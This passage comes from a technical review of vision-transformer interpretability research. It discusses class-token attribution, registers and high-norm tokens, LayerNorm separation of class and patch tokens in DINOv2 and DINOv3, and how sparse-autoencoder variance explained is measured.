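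### Signs of a contribution from earlier layers

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, provide some evidence on the other side. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the MLPs of another model, on two CLIP models. It turns the input of each MLP into a code z with few active entries, then rebuilds the MLP's output at layer j from the codes of that layer and all earlier ones:

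ŷ_j = Σ_{i ≤ j} z_i W_{i→j},

where W_{i→j} is a learned matrix. Each term of the sum is the contribution of one layer, and its share of the credit depends on how far it points in the direction of the total.

For patch tokens, each layer's own code received most of the credit. Credit for the class token was spread across the network, and several early layers scored at least as high as the last layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues take this to mean that the final class token combines information from many depths.

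However, the scores describe the imitation and may not describe the original network. An early code can help to predict a late output because both depend on the same image. The MLPs are also only one source of the final class token's content, and they contribute little to it directly in the larger CLIP model that Gandelsman and colleagues tested. The spread of credit is therefore compatible with the shuffling result. It is a reason to doubt that early content is irrelevant, but it does not show that the answer depends on that content.

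Chatzoudis and colleagues also replaced all twelve MLPs of CLIP ViT-B/32 with the imitations. Zero-shot accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was 80.42 per cent for the original model, 80.86 per cent with the replacements applied only at the class token, and 68.74 per cent with them applied only at the patch tokens. Small errors in the class token's MLP updates thus affect the network less than errors in the patches' updates, although the comparison is uneven because there are 49 patches and one class token.

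One of their tests also shows that accuracy can barely change even when a model's output probabilities shift. They rebuilt the last MLP's output at the class token without the layer that had the most credit. On the COCO photographs, accuracy fell only from 43.26 to 42.78 per cent, but the KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the output probabilities had moved, rose from 0.010 to 0.116. On the ImageNet classes, the same removal lowered accuracy by almost 6 points. The shuffling experiment measured only accuracy, so early class tokens could have shifted the models' probabilities without changing enough answers to affect the score noticeably. Huang and Chang's logit difference can detect such shifts.

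## Whether the class token is a weighted sum of the patches

When a model classifies an image from its class token, researchers often explain the result with an attention map, which shades each patch by the weight that the class token gives it in the last layer. If the brightest patches cover a dog's head, they conclude that the model recognised the dog by its head. That conclusion relies on the patch integration assumption, which is that the final class token is an attention-weighted average of the final patch tokens.

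### The four parts of the last update

Lappe and Giese tested the assumption on DINOv2. They treat registers and the residual connection in separate equations, which together divide the class token after the last attention step into four parts:

o = Σ_patches a_i v_i + Σ_registers a_j v_j + a_cls v_cls + o_prev.

Each a is an attention weight, each v is the value vector of the token that receives the weight, and o_prev is the class token's state after the previous layer. The parts, in order, are the patch contribution, the register contribution, the class token's attention to itself, and the skip contribution, which the residual (skip) connection adds unchanged. An attention map shows only the weights in the patch contribution. The skip contribution has no attention weight, so its influence depends on its vector length relative to the other parts.

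Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, the patch contribution is (1, 0), the skip contribution is (0, 9), and the other two parts are zero. The total is (1, 9). The cosine of two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The total has a cosine of 1/√82, or 0.11, with the patch contribution and 0.99 with the skip contribution. If the patch contribution were (−1, 0) instead, the new total would still have a cosine of 0.98 with the old one. The attention map would look the same whether the skip contribution was (0, 9) or zero.

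The patches can still matter when the skip contribution is long. If the skip contribution were (0, 9) for every image, all the differences between images would come from the patches, and the constant would not help a classifier tell the images apart. A fair test therefore has to compare how the parts vary from image to image.

### Comparing how the parts vary

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes this comparison. A researcher puts one vector per image into the rows of a matrix X, puts a second set of vectors for the same images into Y, and subtracts the average image from each. The score is

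CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √( tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ) ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. XXᵀ is a table of dot products between every pair of images, and the numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating or rescaling all the vectors in one set does not change the score.

Suppose four pictures show a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a car indoors and a car outdoors. If X separates dogs from cars, with values (1, 1, −1, −1), and Y separates indoors from outdoors, with values (1, −1, 1, −1), their CKA is 0. If a third set of vectors records both differences, but spreads indoor and outdoor scenes three times as far apart as dogs and cars, its CKA with X is only 0.11, even though it contains everything in X. CKA mostly reflects the largest differences between images, so a low score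 does not prove that information is missing.

### Early measurements of the skip connection

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how much each layer of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet changed the tokens. They divided the length of the vector that arrived through the skip connection by the length of the update added to it. In the first half of the network, this ratio was high for the class token and lower for the patch tokens. In the second half, the pattern reversed. The class token therefore changed little at first and received relatively large updates later, as the patch integration assumption would require, but the ratio does not show how much of those updates came from patches.

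They also trained models without skip connections in one block. Removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by 4 per cent, and the representations before and after that block had little similarity. Skip connections therefore carry much of a representation forward.

Raghu and colleagues also compared models trained with a class token and models trained to classify from the average of the patch tokens. With a class token, final patch tokens from the interior of the image had their highest CKA with the input patch at their own position. This match was much less clear in models trained on the average. The researchers also trained linear probes, using ten images per class, to classify ImageNet images from one token. In the model trained on the average, a single final token worked about as well as all tokens pooled, but in the class-token model, single patch tokens worked poorly,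 probably because they still represented their own locations.

When Vilas and colleagues applied models' own classifiers to single patches, they found the reverse order, and the average-patch model scored lowest. The two studies tested different networks, and a few-shot probe can use directions that a model's own classifier does not. The disagreement matters for attention maps because a weighted sum of patches shows where the evidence is only if each patch describes its own part of the image.

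### Patches that stop describing their own location

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that attention maps from DINOv2 had bright spots on empty background, unlike maps from the original DINO. In the giant DINOv2, most final patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37 per cent had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens became distinct around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. They tended to form where a patch looked much like its neighbours, so the network could discard the local detail without losing much information.

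Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to find out what the tokens contained. A probe could identify a token's position in the grid 41.7 per cent of the time for ordinary patches and 22.8 per cent for high-norm ones. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their patch. But they were better for classifying the whole image, as the accuracy of probes that received only one token per image shows:

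| Token given to the probe | ImageNet (%) | Aircraft models (%) | Bird species (%) | Car models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| Random high-norm patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Random ordinary patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 10.8 |

The advantage of high-norm patches is small on ImageNet and very large on the three fine-grained tasks. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. An attention map would attribute that information to the small area each patch covers, such as a piece of sky or wall.

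They gave the model register tokens to store this information instead. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but they used four in most experiments. In a Large DINOv2 model, registers raised ImageNet accuracy only from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent. Registers helped much more with a method that finds objects from patch features without labels, and the method's score on one benchmark rose from 35.3 to 55.4. With OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, the same score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

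*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), a replication study, narrows some of these claims. A Base OpenCLIP model had at least as many high-norm tokens as a much larger one, so model size alone does not determine which models have them. In that Base model, high-norm patches gave 69.48 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and ordinary patches gave 59.22 per cent, so the high-norm tokens again held information about the whole image. The loss of local information was less consistent. In the giant DINOv2, a position probe was 45.48 per cent accurate on ordinary tokens and 7.60 per cent accurate on high-norm ones, but in the OpenCLIP model it was slightly more accurate on high-norm tokens. The Large DINOv2 also had bright spots in its attention maps at patches with ordinary norms, so a token's norm is not a reliable way to find every misleading patch.

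When Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a classifier the registers as well as the class token and the average patch from a Base DINOv2, its score fell from 85.07 to 84.92 per cent. The registers probably duplicate information already in the class token, as they would if the class token had copied it from them.

### How a few tokens draw most of the attention

Lu and colleagues followed high-norm tokens through the middle layers of CLIP ViT-L/14. Only two or three form naturally in each image. These tokens first attend strongly to themselves and to the class token, and within a few layers they become attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention from all other tokens. When the researchers masked the strongest sink, another patch took its place, and the replacements followed a rough order. Removing such a patch from the input may therefore only move the sink to another patch.

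*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers (2025)* traces the high norms to a sparse set of neurons. It moves the effect into an extra token at test time, without retraining the model. Models with these test-time registers performed about as well as those trained with registers.

Researchers have disagreed about whether high-norm tokens contain anything specific to the image. According to Lappe and Giese, Wang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that they do not, because the high-norm tokens of different images point in almost the same direction. Lappe and Giese found that registers also point in almost the same direction across images. Just before the last layer of the giant DINOv2, the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images.

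They attribute this to a few dimensions with extreme values, which dominate the cosine. Take the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) from two images. Their cosine is 0.9999, although they differ completely in the last two dimensions. If the network multiplies the first dimension by 0.01, they become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.5. LayerNorm in DINOv2 similarly shrinks the extreme dimensions before attention. The key and value matrices can then filter out what remains of them. Linear probes can do the same, which is why Darcet and colleagues found image information that the cosine did not reveal.

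### Cutting off the patches or the registers

This explanation shows that registers can hold information about the image. To find out whether the class token uses it, Lappe and Giese studied four sizes of DINOv2 on photographs from the COCO dataset. In the versions with registers, they measured how the class token divided its last-layer attention between registers and patches. They then zeroed its attention to one group and computed the CKA between the restricted output and the normal one. In these tests they left out the skip connection, which they examined separately in the versions without registers.

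| DINOv2 size | Parameters | With registers: last-layer attention | With registers: output from patches alone | Without registers: skip and patch contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | Mostly to patches | Almost matches the normal output | Both substantial |
| Base | 86 million | Mostly to patches | Almost matches the normal output | Both substantial |
| Large | 300 million | More to registers | Matches poorly | Both substantial |
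| Giant | 1,100 million | More to registers | Matches poorly, and worse than registers alone | Skip contribution dominates |

In the giant model, the class token attended mainly to patches for some images and almost ignored them for others. The register-only output also tracked the normal output in this model. This is also good evidence that registers hold image information, because registers with the same content for every image could not reproduce the similarities between images. Parodi and colleagues found that registers from other images worked just as well, but they tested small models, in which the class token relies mostly on patches.

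Lappe and Giese repeated the comparison with a classifier. They trained it on the normal output for one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on restricted outputs for one other image per class. A prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top five. The classifier did poorly with patches alone in the two larger models.

They infer that these models do not extract class information from the final patches. The test does not quite establish this, because the classifier would also fail if the patch contribution encoded the category along directions it does not use. The result does show that the patch contribution cannot replace the full output, which is enough to undermine the attention map as an explanation of that output.

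In one example from the giant model with registers, the attention map looks clean, but the features it selects have a cosine of −0.0092 with the full output of the last layer. If that output is a plain sum, the negative value means that the other parts cancelled the patch contribution along its own direction, because a perpendicular register contribution would have left a small positive cosine, as in the toy case. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is not always this severe. A single cosine also cannot separate what is specific to an image from what all images share. The CKA results are stronger evidence because CKA removes the shared part.

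The same problem can arise without registers. In the three smaller models, the class token changed direction sharply in the last layer, which suggests that it took much of its content from the patches there. In the giant model, it turned gradually and had nearly reached its final direction before the last layer, which made only small corrections. CKA confirmed that the patch contribution alone matched the output of the larger models poorly.

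Lappe and Giese suspect that large models have more capacity than the training task requires and so finish most of the image-level work before the last layer. To make attention maps reliable, they recommend building models without registers and without a skip connection for the class token. They did not train such a model, so it is unclear whether one would classify as well.

The class token and the registers start with the same values for every image, so everything they later hold about a particular image must still have come from patches in some layer. In the giant model, however, the final patches, weighted by the last layer's attention, do not account for the class token's final value.

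### Following contributions through values and heads

Patch attribution therefore has a better chance if it covers more than the last layer. Gandelsman and colleagues use the fact that the skip contribution is itself a sum of earlier updates. They split every attention update to the class token in CLIP by layer l, head h and token position i:

c_{i,l,h} = P α_i^{l,h} W_VO^{l,h} z_i^{l−1}.

Here z is the input token, α is its attention weight, W_VO is the head's combined value and output matrix, and P maps the class token into CLIP's shared image-text space. Adding the terms over layers and heads gives one vector for each patch. The dot product of that vector with the text vector for "dog" measures how much the patch directly contributes to the output's similarity to "dog".

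A patch's contribution can be very different from its attention weight. A patch with a weight of 0.3 contributes nothing to "dog" if its transformed value is perpendicular to the text vector, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.5 if its transformed value has a dot product of 5 with that vector.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with object outlines. Their method correctly classified 75.21 per cent of pixels as object or background, compared with 65.67 per cent for raw attention and 70.27 per cent for the best other method they tried. The class token's own position had a negligible direct effect on zero-shot accuracy, so almost all of the useful attention terms came from patch positions.

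Different heads also contribute different kinds of content, such as shapes, colours or places. In one test, CLIP classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds in images whose backgrounds were often misleading. Replacing the direct contributions of heads associated with location with their averages raised a ViT-L/14's accuracy on the hardest group of images from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Doing the same with random heads reached 57.7 per cent in the best of five trials. An attention map averaged over heads does not separate what a patch contributes about the bird from what it contributes about the place.

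*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned these contributions into features for locating objects. They kept CLIP frozen and added up each patch's contributions over the heads of one layer. On COCO, they averaged the features inside each object's box and checked whether the closest text vector belonged to the right category. Region accuracy is the share of boxes for which it did. Pointing accuracy is the share of cases in which the patch that best matches the category's text vector lies inside the box.

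| Features from the last layer | Region accuracy, ViT-B/16 (%) | Pointing accuracy, ViT-B/16 (%) | Region accuracy, ViT-L/14 (%) | Pointing accuracy, ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch tokens | 11.3 | 19.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| Patch values, without attention weights | 8.4 | 21.8 | 7.4 | 26.4 |
| Attention output at the patches | 35.7 | 48.9 | 37.9 | 55.5 |
| Attention output plus skip connection | 15.1 | 19.2 | 9.9 | 13.8 |
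| Patch contributions to the class token | 43.1 | 65.7 | 47.1 | 68.9 |

The largest loss occurs when the skip connection adds each patch's earlier state to its attention output. The category is still in the sum, but the older content makes it harder to match with text. The gap between values and contributions shows that the class token's attention weights carry useful information when combined with the values they multiply.

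The comparison somewhat favours contributions, because CLIP's training sets no target for the final patches. Contributions also did better in segmentation, where the model must label every part of the image. With a ViT-B/16, using contributions directly gave an average overlap score of 25.6 over five benchmarks, compared with 11.9 for final patches. The full TraceCLIP method, which also spreads information between related patches, reached 39.8, compared with 38.2 for the best earlier method that needed no training.

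These results make a good case for tracing contributions in CLIP, but they do not contradict Lappe and Giese. Liu and colleagues measured how well patch contributions locate objects, not how much of the final class token they make up. Gandelsman and colleagues' full sum is exact apart from details of normalisation, but it records only which position a head read from. If that position is a sink in the background, the sum attributes information to the background even though it came from the object several layers earlier. In a model with registers, the sum would attribute some of the information to the registers, which have no position in the image.

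### Removing patches during the computation

Removing tokens avoids this difficulty, because the effect of a removal includes all the indirect routes in later layers. Wyatt and colleagues kept random square regions covering about a tenth of the patches from a chosen layer onwards, and repeated this 1,000 times per image. They defined the impact of patch i as

Δ_i = average probability of the original prediction when i stays − average probability when i goes.

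In seven of the eight models they tested, including three sizes of DINOv3, the patches with the most impact were mainly on the object. Impact outside the object's box scored about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 would mean that impact was spread evenly. In Base DINOv3, the ranking of patches was also similar at different depths (average rank correlation 0.90). Object patches therefore matter to the prediction even where an attention map may not show how. But most of the classifiers also received the average patch, so some of this impact may have bypassed the class token.

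Predictions also depended on tokens that correspond to no part of the image. After a removal at layer six, the Base DINOv3 kept its original prediction 49.4 per cent of the time. When Wyatt and colleagues also removed the class token and the four registers and classified from the average patch token, it kept that prediction 3.9 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining impact was still on the object.

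SigLIP 2, the eighth model, has neither a class token nor registers while its layers run, so its sinks form on patches, where random removal can delete them. Under such removal it kept its prediction only 8.7 per cent of the time. Protecting the five patch tokens with the largest norms, out of 441, raised this to 36.6 per cent, while protecting five random patches raised it to 11.7. Protecting the largest-norm tokens also shifted the measured impact of the other patches onto the object, lowering the score outside the box from 0.95 to 0.36. Adding an empty token made almost no difference, but adding a test-time register that took over the high-norm activations raised the share of predictions kept to 30.9 per cent. The model therefore depended on the content of the sinks, not just on having an extra position to attend to.

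## How far apart class and patch tokens lie in activation space

Two tokens can hold the same content and still point in very different directions. Researchers measure the angle between them by cosine similarity. For the class token c and the N patch tokens p_i of one image, the average is

s = (1/N) Σ_i (c · p_i) / (‖c‖ ‖p_i‖).

A negative score means the patches, on average, point away from the class token. In the 1,024 dimensions of a Large model, two random directions nearly always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, so unrelated vectors would score near zero.

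### What the angle can and cannot show

A class token and a patch token can encode the same information and still have a low cosine similarity. Suppose each token has three numbers, and the third is 1 for a dog and −1 for a car. The same linear probe could identify the dog from either a class token (10, 0, 1) or a patch token (0, 10, 1), but their cosine similarity is only 0.01. Conversely, tokens with different content can have a cosine similarity near 1 if they share a few very large components, as registers from different images do in DINOv2.

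*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports the same problem in language models, where a few "rogue" dimensions dominate cosine similarity. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two tokens at the start of a text is above 0.99.

A high cosine also doesn't show where the class token got its content. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, compared each final patch token with the class token in a supervised ViT-B/16, and found the highest cosines mostly in the background. Accuracy did not fall when they masked up to 70 per cent of the input patches, starting with those with the highest cosines, but it dropped sharply when they started with the lowest. They conclude that information about the object spreads into background patches, which the model uses as a shortcut. The masking results are consistent with this spread, but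 they don't show that the model relies on the background, because it did just as well with those patches masked.

### Where the two kinds of token separate

Marouani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the class token and the patch tokens before and after each operation in a DINOv2 ViT-L, averaging over 1,000 images and all 24 layers. Self-attention markedly raised the similarity, as expected, since attention outputs at all positions are weighted sums of the same value vectors. The MLP also raised it. LayerScale, which multiplies each dimension of an update by a learned factor, had little effect after attention but lowered the similarity after the MLP.

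The LayerNorm just before attention sharply reduced the similarity between class and patch tokens, to about zero or below. Similarity among the patch tokens fell only slightly and stayed positive, so the LayerNorm was not simply pushing all tokens apart.

Marouani and colleagues repeated the check on DeiT-III, a supervised model, and on two variants of DINOv2, one with registers and one with an attention bias. The attention bias adds a learned key and value to every head, which prevents high-norm tokens without adding tokens to the sequence. In every model, the LayerNorm separated the class token from the patches. Their similarity after the LayerNorm was negative in DeiT-III and the original DINOv2, and close to zero in the two variants.

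The separation was strongest in the first layers and near the end. Marouani and colleagues suggest this is because the class token's starting vector is very unlike a patch token, and the late layers are close to the training losses.

### How one LayerNorm can treat them differently

The class token and the patch tokens share the LayerNorm's weights, so the separation must come from differences already in the tokens. Dividing a token by its standard deviation changes its length but not its direction. Only subtracting the mean and applying each dimension's learned gain and offset can change the angle between tokens.

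If a class token is (3, −3, 4, −4, 0, 0) and a patch token is (3, −3, 0, 0, 4, −4), both have a mean of zero and a squared length of 50. They overlap only in the first two dimensions, so their dot product is 18 and their cosine is 18/50, or 0.36. If the LayerNorm has a gain of 0.1 on those two dimensions, a gain of 1 on the others and no offset, the dot product falls to 0.18, each squared length to 32.18 and the cosine to about 0.006. These figures leave out the division by the standard deviation, which is the same for both tokens.

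The cosine can also turn negative if the tokens have opposite signs in some dimensions. The vectors (3, −3, 1, −1) and (3, −3, −1, 1) have a cosine of 0.8, and a gain of 0.1 on the first two dimensions changes it to −0.83.

None of these gains is zero, so the rescaled tokens keep all the information in the originals except each token's mean and length. The rescaling makes class and patch tokens less similar without removing the content they share, and it changes which components dominate the queries, keys and values that attention computes next. The residual stream keeps the original vectors, so the distance between the two kinds of token depends on where in the layer a researcher measures it.

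This mechanism can work in a real model only if class and patch tokens use different dimensions. Marouani and colleagues checked for this in a DINOv2 ViT-L with attention bias by plotting the dimensions with the largest average magnitudes early, midway and late in the network. Some dimensions were large for only one kind of token. For example, one of the largest dimensions near the end had high values in patches and values near zero in the class token. The two kinds of token shared fewer of these dimensions in deeper layers. The plots show only the five patches with the highest values in the chosen dimensions, so they may exaggerate how strongly a typical patch uses those dimensions.

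The technical report *DINOv3* (2025) describes a related pattern in a model with 7 billion parameters. A few dimensions had very large values that were consistent across patches and images and grew with depth. The final LayerNorm learned to scale them down substantially. Removing these dimensions after training made little difference to performance, which suggests that they held little information about individual images. However, suppressing them during training reduced performance.

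Large dimensions may also have a purpose other than separating tokens. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) shows that one large dimension with a small gain can control the size of the whole normalised vector. If the dimension makes up a fraction r of the vector's length, and its gain is at most ε times the largest gain λ, the normalised vector's root-mean-square value is at most

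λ √((1 − r²) + ε²r²).

With r = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.61λ, compared with λ without an outlier. A dimension that is large only in patches could therefore shrink the patches' input to attention, with the change in angle as a side effect.

### Giving each kind of token its own weights

Marouani and colleagues argue that a model with shared weights has to use some of its capacity to separate the two kinds of token. To test this, they trained DINOv2 ViT-L models with attention bias and gave the class token and the patches separate LayerNorm and LayerScale weights in every layer. This increased the parameter count by only 0.05 per cent and further lowered the similarity between class and patch tokens after normalisation.

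In some versions they also separated larger parts of the first eight layers, a third of the network. The table gives ImageNet accuracy from a linear probe on the class token, and average scores on three segmentation and three depth datasets. Segmentation is measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between predicted and true regions by their combined area. Depth is measured by error, so lower is better.

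| Parts with separate weights | Extra parameters (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.4 | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalisation | 0.05 | 85.1 | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Queries, keys and values | About 8 | 85.4 | 64.7 | 1.211 |
| Normalisation; queries, keys and values | 8 | 85.2 | 66.6 | 1.165 |
| Normalisation; attention output | 3 | 85.3 | 66.1 | 1.191 |
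| Normalisation; MLP | 22 | 85.1 | 65.2 | 1.189 |
| Normalisation and all the other parts | 33 | 85.3 | 66.1 | 1.174 |

Separate normalisation improved segmentation by 1.1 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.3. The final design, which also separates the matrices that produce queries, keys and values in the first third of the network, improved segmentation by 2.1 points and lowered accuracy by 0.2.

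Separate weights helped most in the early layers. With separate normalisation for class and patch tokens throughout the network, also separating all the other weights in the first half gave 65.7 mIoU. Doing so in the second half instead gave 64.5, which is no better than the original model and worse than separate normalisation alone. But the LayerNorms near the end also push the tokens far apart, so the size of the separation in a layer is a poor guide to whether that layer needs separate weights.

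The final design had smaller effects at other model sizes. Averaging the scores on the three segmentation datasets gives these results:

| Model | ImageNet, shared weights (%) | ImageNet, final design (%) | Segmentation, shared weights (mIoU) | Segmentation, final design (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Base, attention bias | 80.4 | 80.6 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| DINOv2 Large, attention bias | 85.4 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 66.6 |
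| DINOv2 Large, registers | 85.3 | 85.3 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 Large, neither | 85.3 | 85.3 | 64.0 | 65.9 |
| DINOv2 Huge, attention bias | 86.2 | 86.1 | 66.1 | 66.6 |
| DeiT-III Base, attention bias | 81.8 | 81.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 |

Marouani and colleagues chose their design using the model that showed the largest gain and the same benchmarks, so part of that gain may reflect the choice. The gains with registers and with neither remedy are better evidence that the method works in Large models. A Large DeiT-III did not benefit. Its segmentation score peaked midway through training and then fell, with or without separate weights. Marouani and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a loss on the patch tokens.

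### Conflict or extra parameters

Extra parameters alone cannot explain these results. Separate normalisation, which increased the parameter count by 0.05 per cent, helped much more than separate queries, keys and values without it, which increased the count by 8 per cent. Adding a separate MLP increased the count by 22 per cent and gave slightly worse segmentation results than separate normalisation alone.

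The two kinds of token also seem to need much the same processing. In another version, Marouani and colleagues gave the class token the patches' query, key and value matrices plus a low-rank correction. A correction of rank 128, out of 1,024 dimensions, increased the parameter count by 1.35 per cent and improved segmentation by 0.3 points over separate normalisation. Fully separate matrices improved it by 1.0 points over the same baseline.

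A conflict between global and local content is harder to show. If the class token harmed the patches by passing through the same layers, keeping it out of those layers should help. Marouani and colleagues tried this with CaiT, where the class token joins after the patch layers and collects information from the patches in two extra layers. Average segmentation fell from 64.0 to 62.7 mIoU without attention bias and from 64.5 to 64.3 with it. The class token's presence in the earlier layers therefore does not seem to be the problem, though a conflict between the losses could remain because the class token's loss still trains the patches in CaiT.

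A simpler explanation is that one gain per dimension suits two differently distributed kinds of token badly. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Separate Normalization in Self-supervised Transformers*, had already made this argument. The gradient for the gain γ_j of dimension j is a sum over all tokens t,

∂L/∂γ_j = Σ_t (∂L/∂y_{t,j}) x̂_{t,j},

where x̂ is the token before the gain and y is the token after it. One class token contributes one term and the patches contribute hundreds, so the patches should dominate. The number of terms doesn't settle the matter, however, because a loss that falls directly on the class token can make its single term large.

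Chen and colleagues trained Base-size MAE models with batch normalisation for the class token, which standardises each dimension across images, and LayerNorm for the patches. Probe accuracy from the class token rose from 52.54 to 59.02 per cent on aircraft models and from 27.63 to 32.51 per cent on flowers. Some of this improvement may come from the switch to batch normalisation. Still, treating the two token types separately helped the class token in MAE, which has no loss on that token, and the patches in DINOv2, which has losses on both. Both results could occur because the shared weights fit the two token types poorly, without any competition over content. To demonstrate a conflict, researchers would have to show that the two losses pull the shared weights in opposing directions, which neither study measured.

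### Similarity during long training

The strongest evidence of tension between global and local content comes from training DINOv3 for a million steps. ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier on the class token kept improving. Segmentation with a linear classifier on the patch tokens declined after about 200,000 steps, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it eventually fell below its early level. Over the same period, the cosine similarity between the class token and the patch tokens gradually rose, which the developers interpret as the patch tokens becoming less local. High-norm tokens were not the cause, because the model had registers and its patch norms stayed stable.

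The rise in similarity need not lower the segmentation score, even if it also makes patches more similar to each other. For example, the patches (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0 with each other and with a class token that points along the third dimension. Adding 3 to the patches' third dimension raises their cosine with the class token to 0.95 and with each other to 0.9, but a linear classifier can still tell them apart because it can ignore a constant. Since the score did fall, the patches must also have changed in ways that made their local content harder to read.

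DINOv3's remedy, Gram anchoring, does not involve the class token. It adds the loss

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

where the rows of X_S are the current model's patch tokens, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds those of an earlier checkpoint. The loss keeps the similarities among patches close to their earlier values but leaves the patches free to rotate together, towards the class token or away from it. Segmentation on the ADE20K dataset rose from 50.3 to 53.6 mIoU, and to 55.7 when the earlier checkpoint processed larger images. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2 to 88.0 per cent. The model could therefore have good local and global features at once, and the similarity to the class token is more likely a symptom of the decline than its cause.

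The decline also occurs in models other than DINOv3. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* that longer training can harm performance on segmentation and similar tasks in sixteen self-supervised methods. Separate weights may address a different problem, since the gains Marouani and colleagues measured from them appeared early in training and then grew.

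Segmentation scores also capture only part of what patches represent. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained DINO models with and without iBOT's patch loss, which DINOv2 and DINOv3 also use. The loss improved segmentation at all four model sizes tested. In the Small and Base models, it made patches harder to match between an image and a crop of it, while colour and texture stayed about as decodable as without the loss. In the Large and Huge models, matching held up or improved, but colour and texture became harder to decode from the last layer. A patch token can therefore become a better indicator that a patch shows a building while losing information about what that part of the building looks like.

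## What variance explained measures, and when it misleads

The directions that a sparse autoencoder learns can describe a token x only as well as its reconstruction x̂ matches that token, so researchers report how close the match is. The usual measure is variance explained. For N tokens with mean x̄, it is

VE = 1 − Σ_n ‖x_n − x̂_n‖² / Σ_n ‖x_n − x̄‖².

Variance explained is one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the tokens from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstruction that outputs the mean for every token scores 0. The ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), so a variance explained of 0.90 is the same as an FVU of 0.10. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses variance explained because raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations.

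The score can also be negative. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors and measured an FVU of 0.22. After they fine-tuned CLIP for classification, the same autoencoder had an FVU of 1.28 on the new vectors, so its output was a worse guess than the mean vector.

### Principal components and effective rank

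Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the simplest example of a reconstruction. It finds the direction v_1 along which the tokens vary most, then the direction v_2 of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to v_1, and so on. The variance along v_i is the eigenvalue λ_i of the tokens' covariance matrix. If a researcher keeps the first k components, then

x̂ = x̄ + Σ_{i≤k} (v_i · (x − x̄)) v_i and VE = Σ_{i≤k} λ_i / Σ_i λ_i.

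If the variances along three principal components are 6, 3 and 1, the first component explains 0.6 of the variance and the first two explain 0.9. No other fixed set of k directions can explain more of the variance than the first k principal components. A sparse autoencoder can explain more with k directions for each token, because it can use different directions for different tokens.

The list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. One way to summarise it is to count the components needed to reach 90 per cent of the variance. Another is the effective rank, which in a common version is

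exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i), where p_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j.

It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and the number of dimensions if the variance is equal in all of them. In the example above it is about 2.5.

Neither number shows what the variation represents. A token could have a high effective rank because it encodes many visual properties or because it contains noise in every direction.

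### Which mean and which average

Some scores divide the reconstruction error by the tokens' squared distance from zero instead of from their mean. If a one-dimensional token has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, a reconstruction that always outputs 10 then scores 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99, although it holds no information about any image. The same reconstruction scores 0 when the distance is measured from the mean.

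Subtracting the mean before training also affects what an autoencoder learns. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares training with and without this step on synthetic data with known directions. The learned directions had an average best cosine of 0.97 with the true ones when the mean was subtracted, and 0.38 when it was not.

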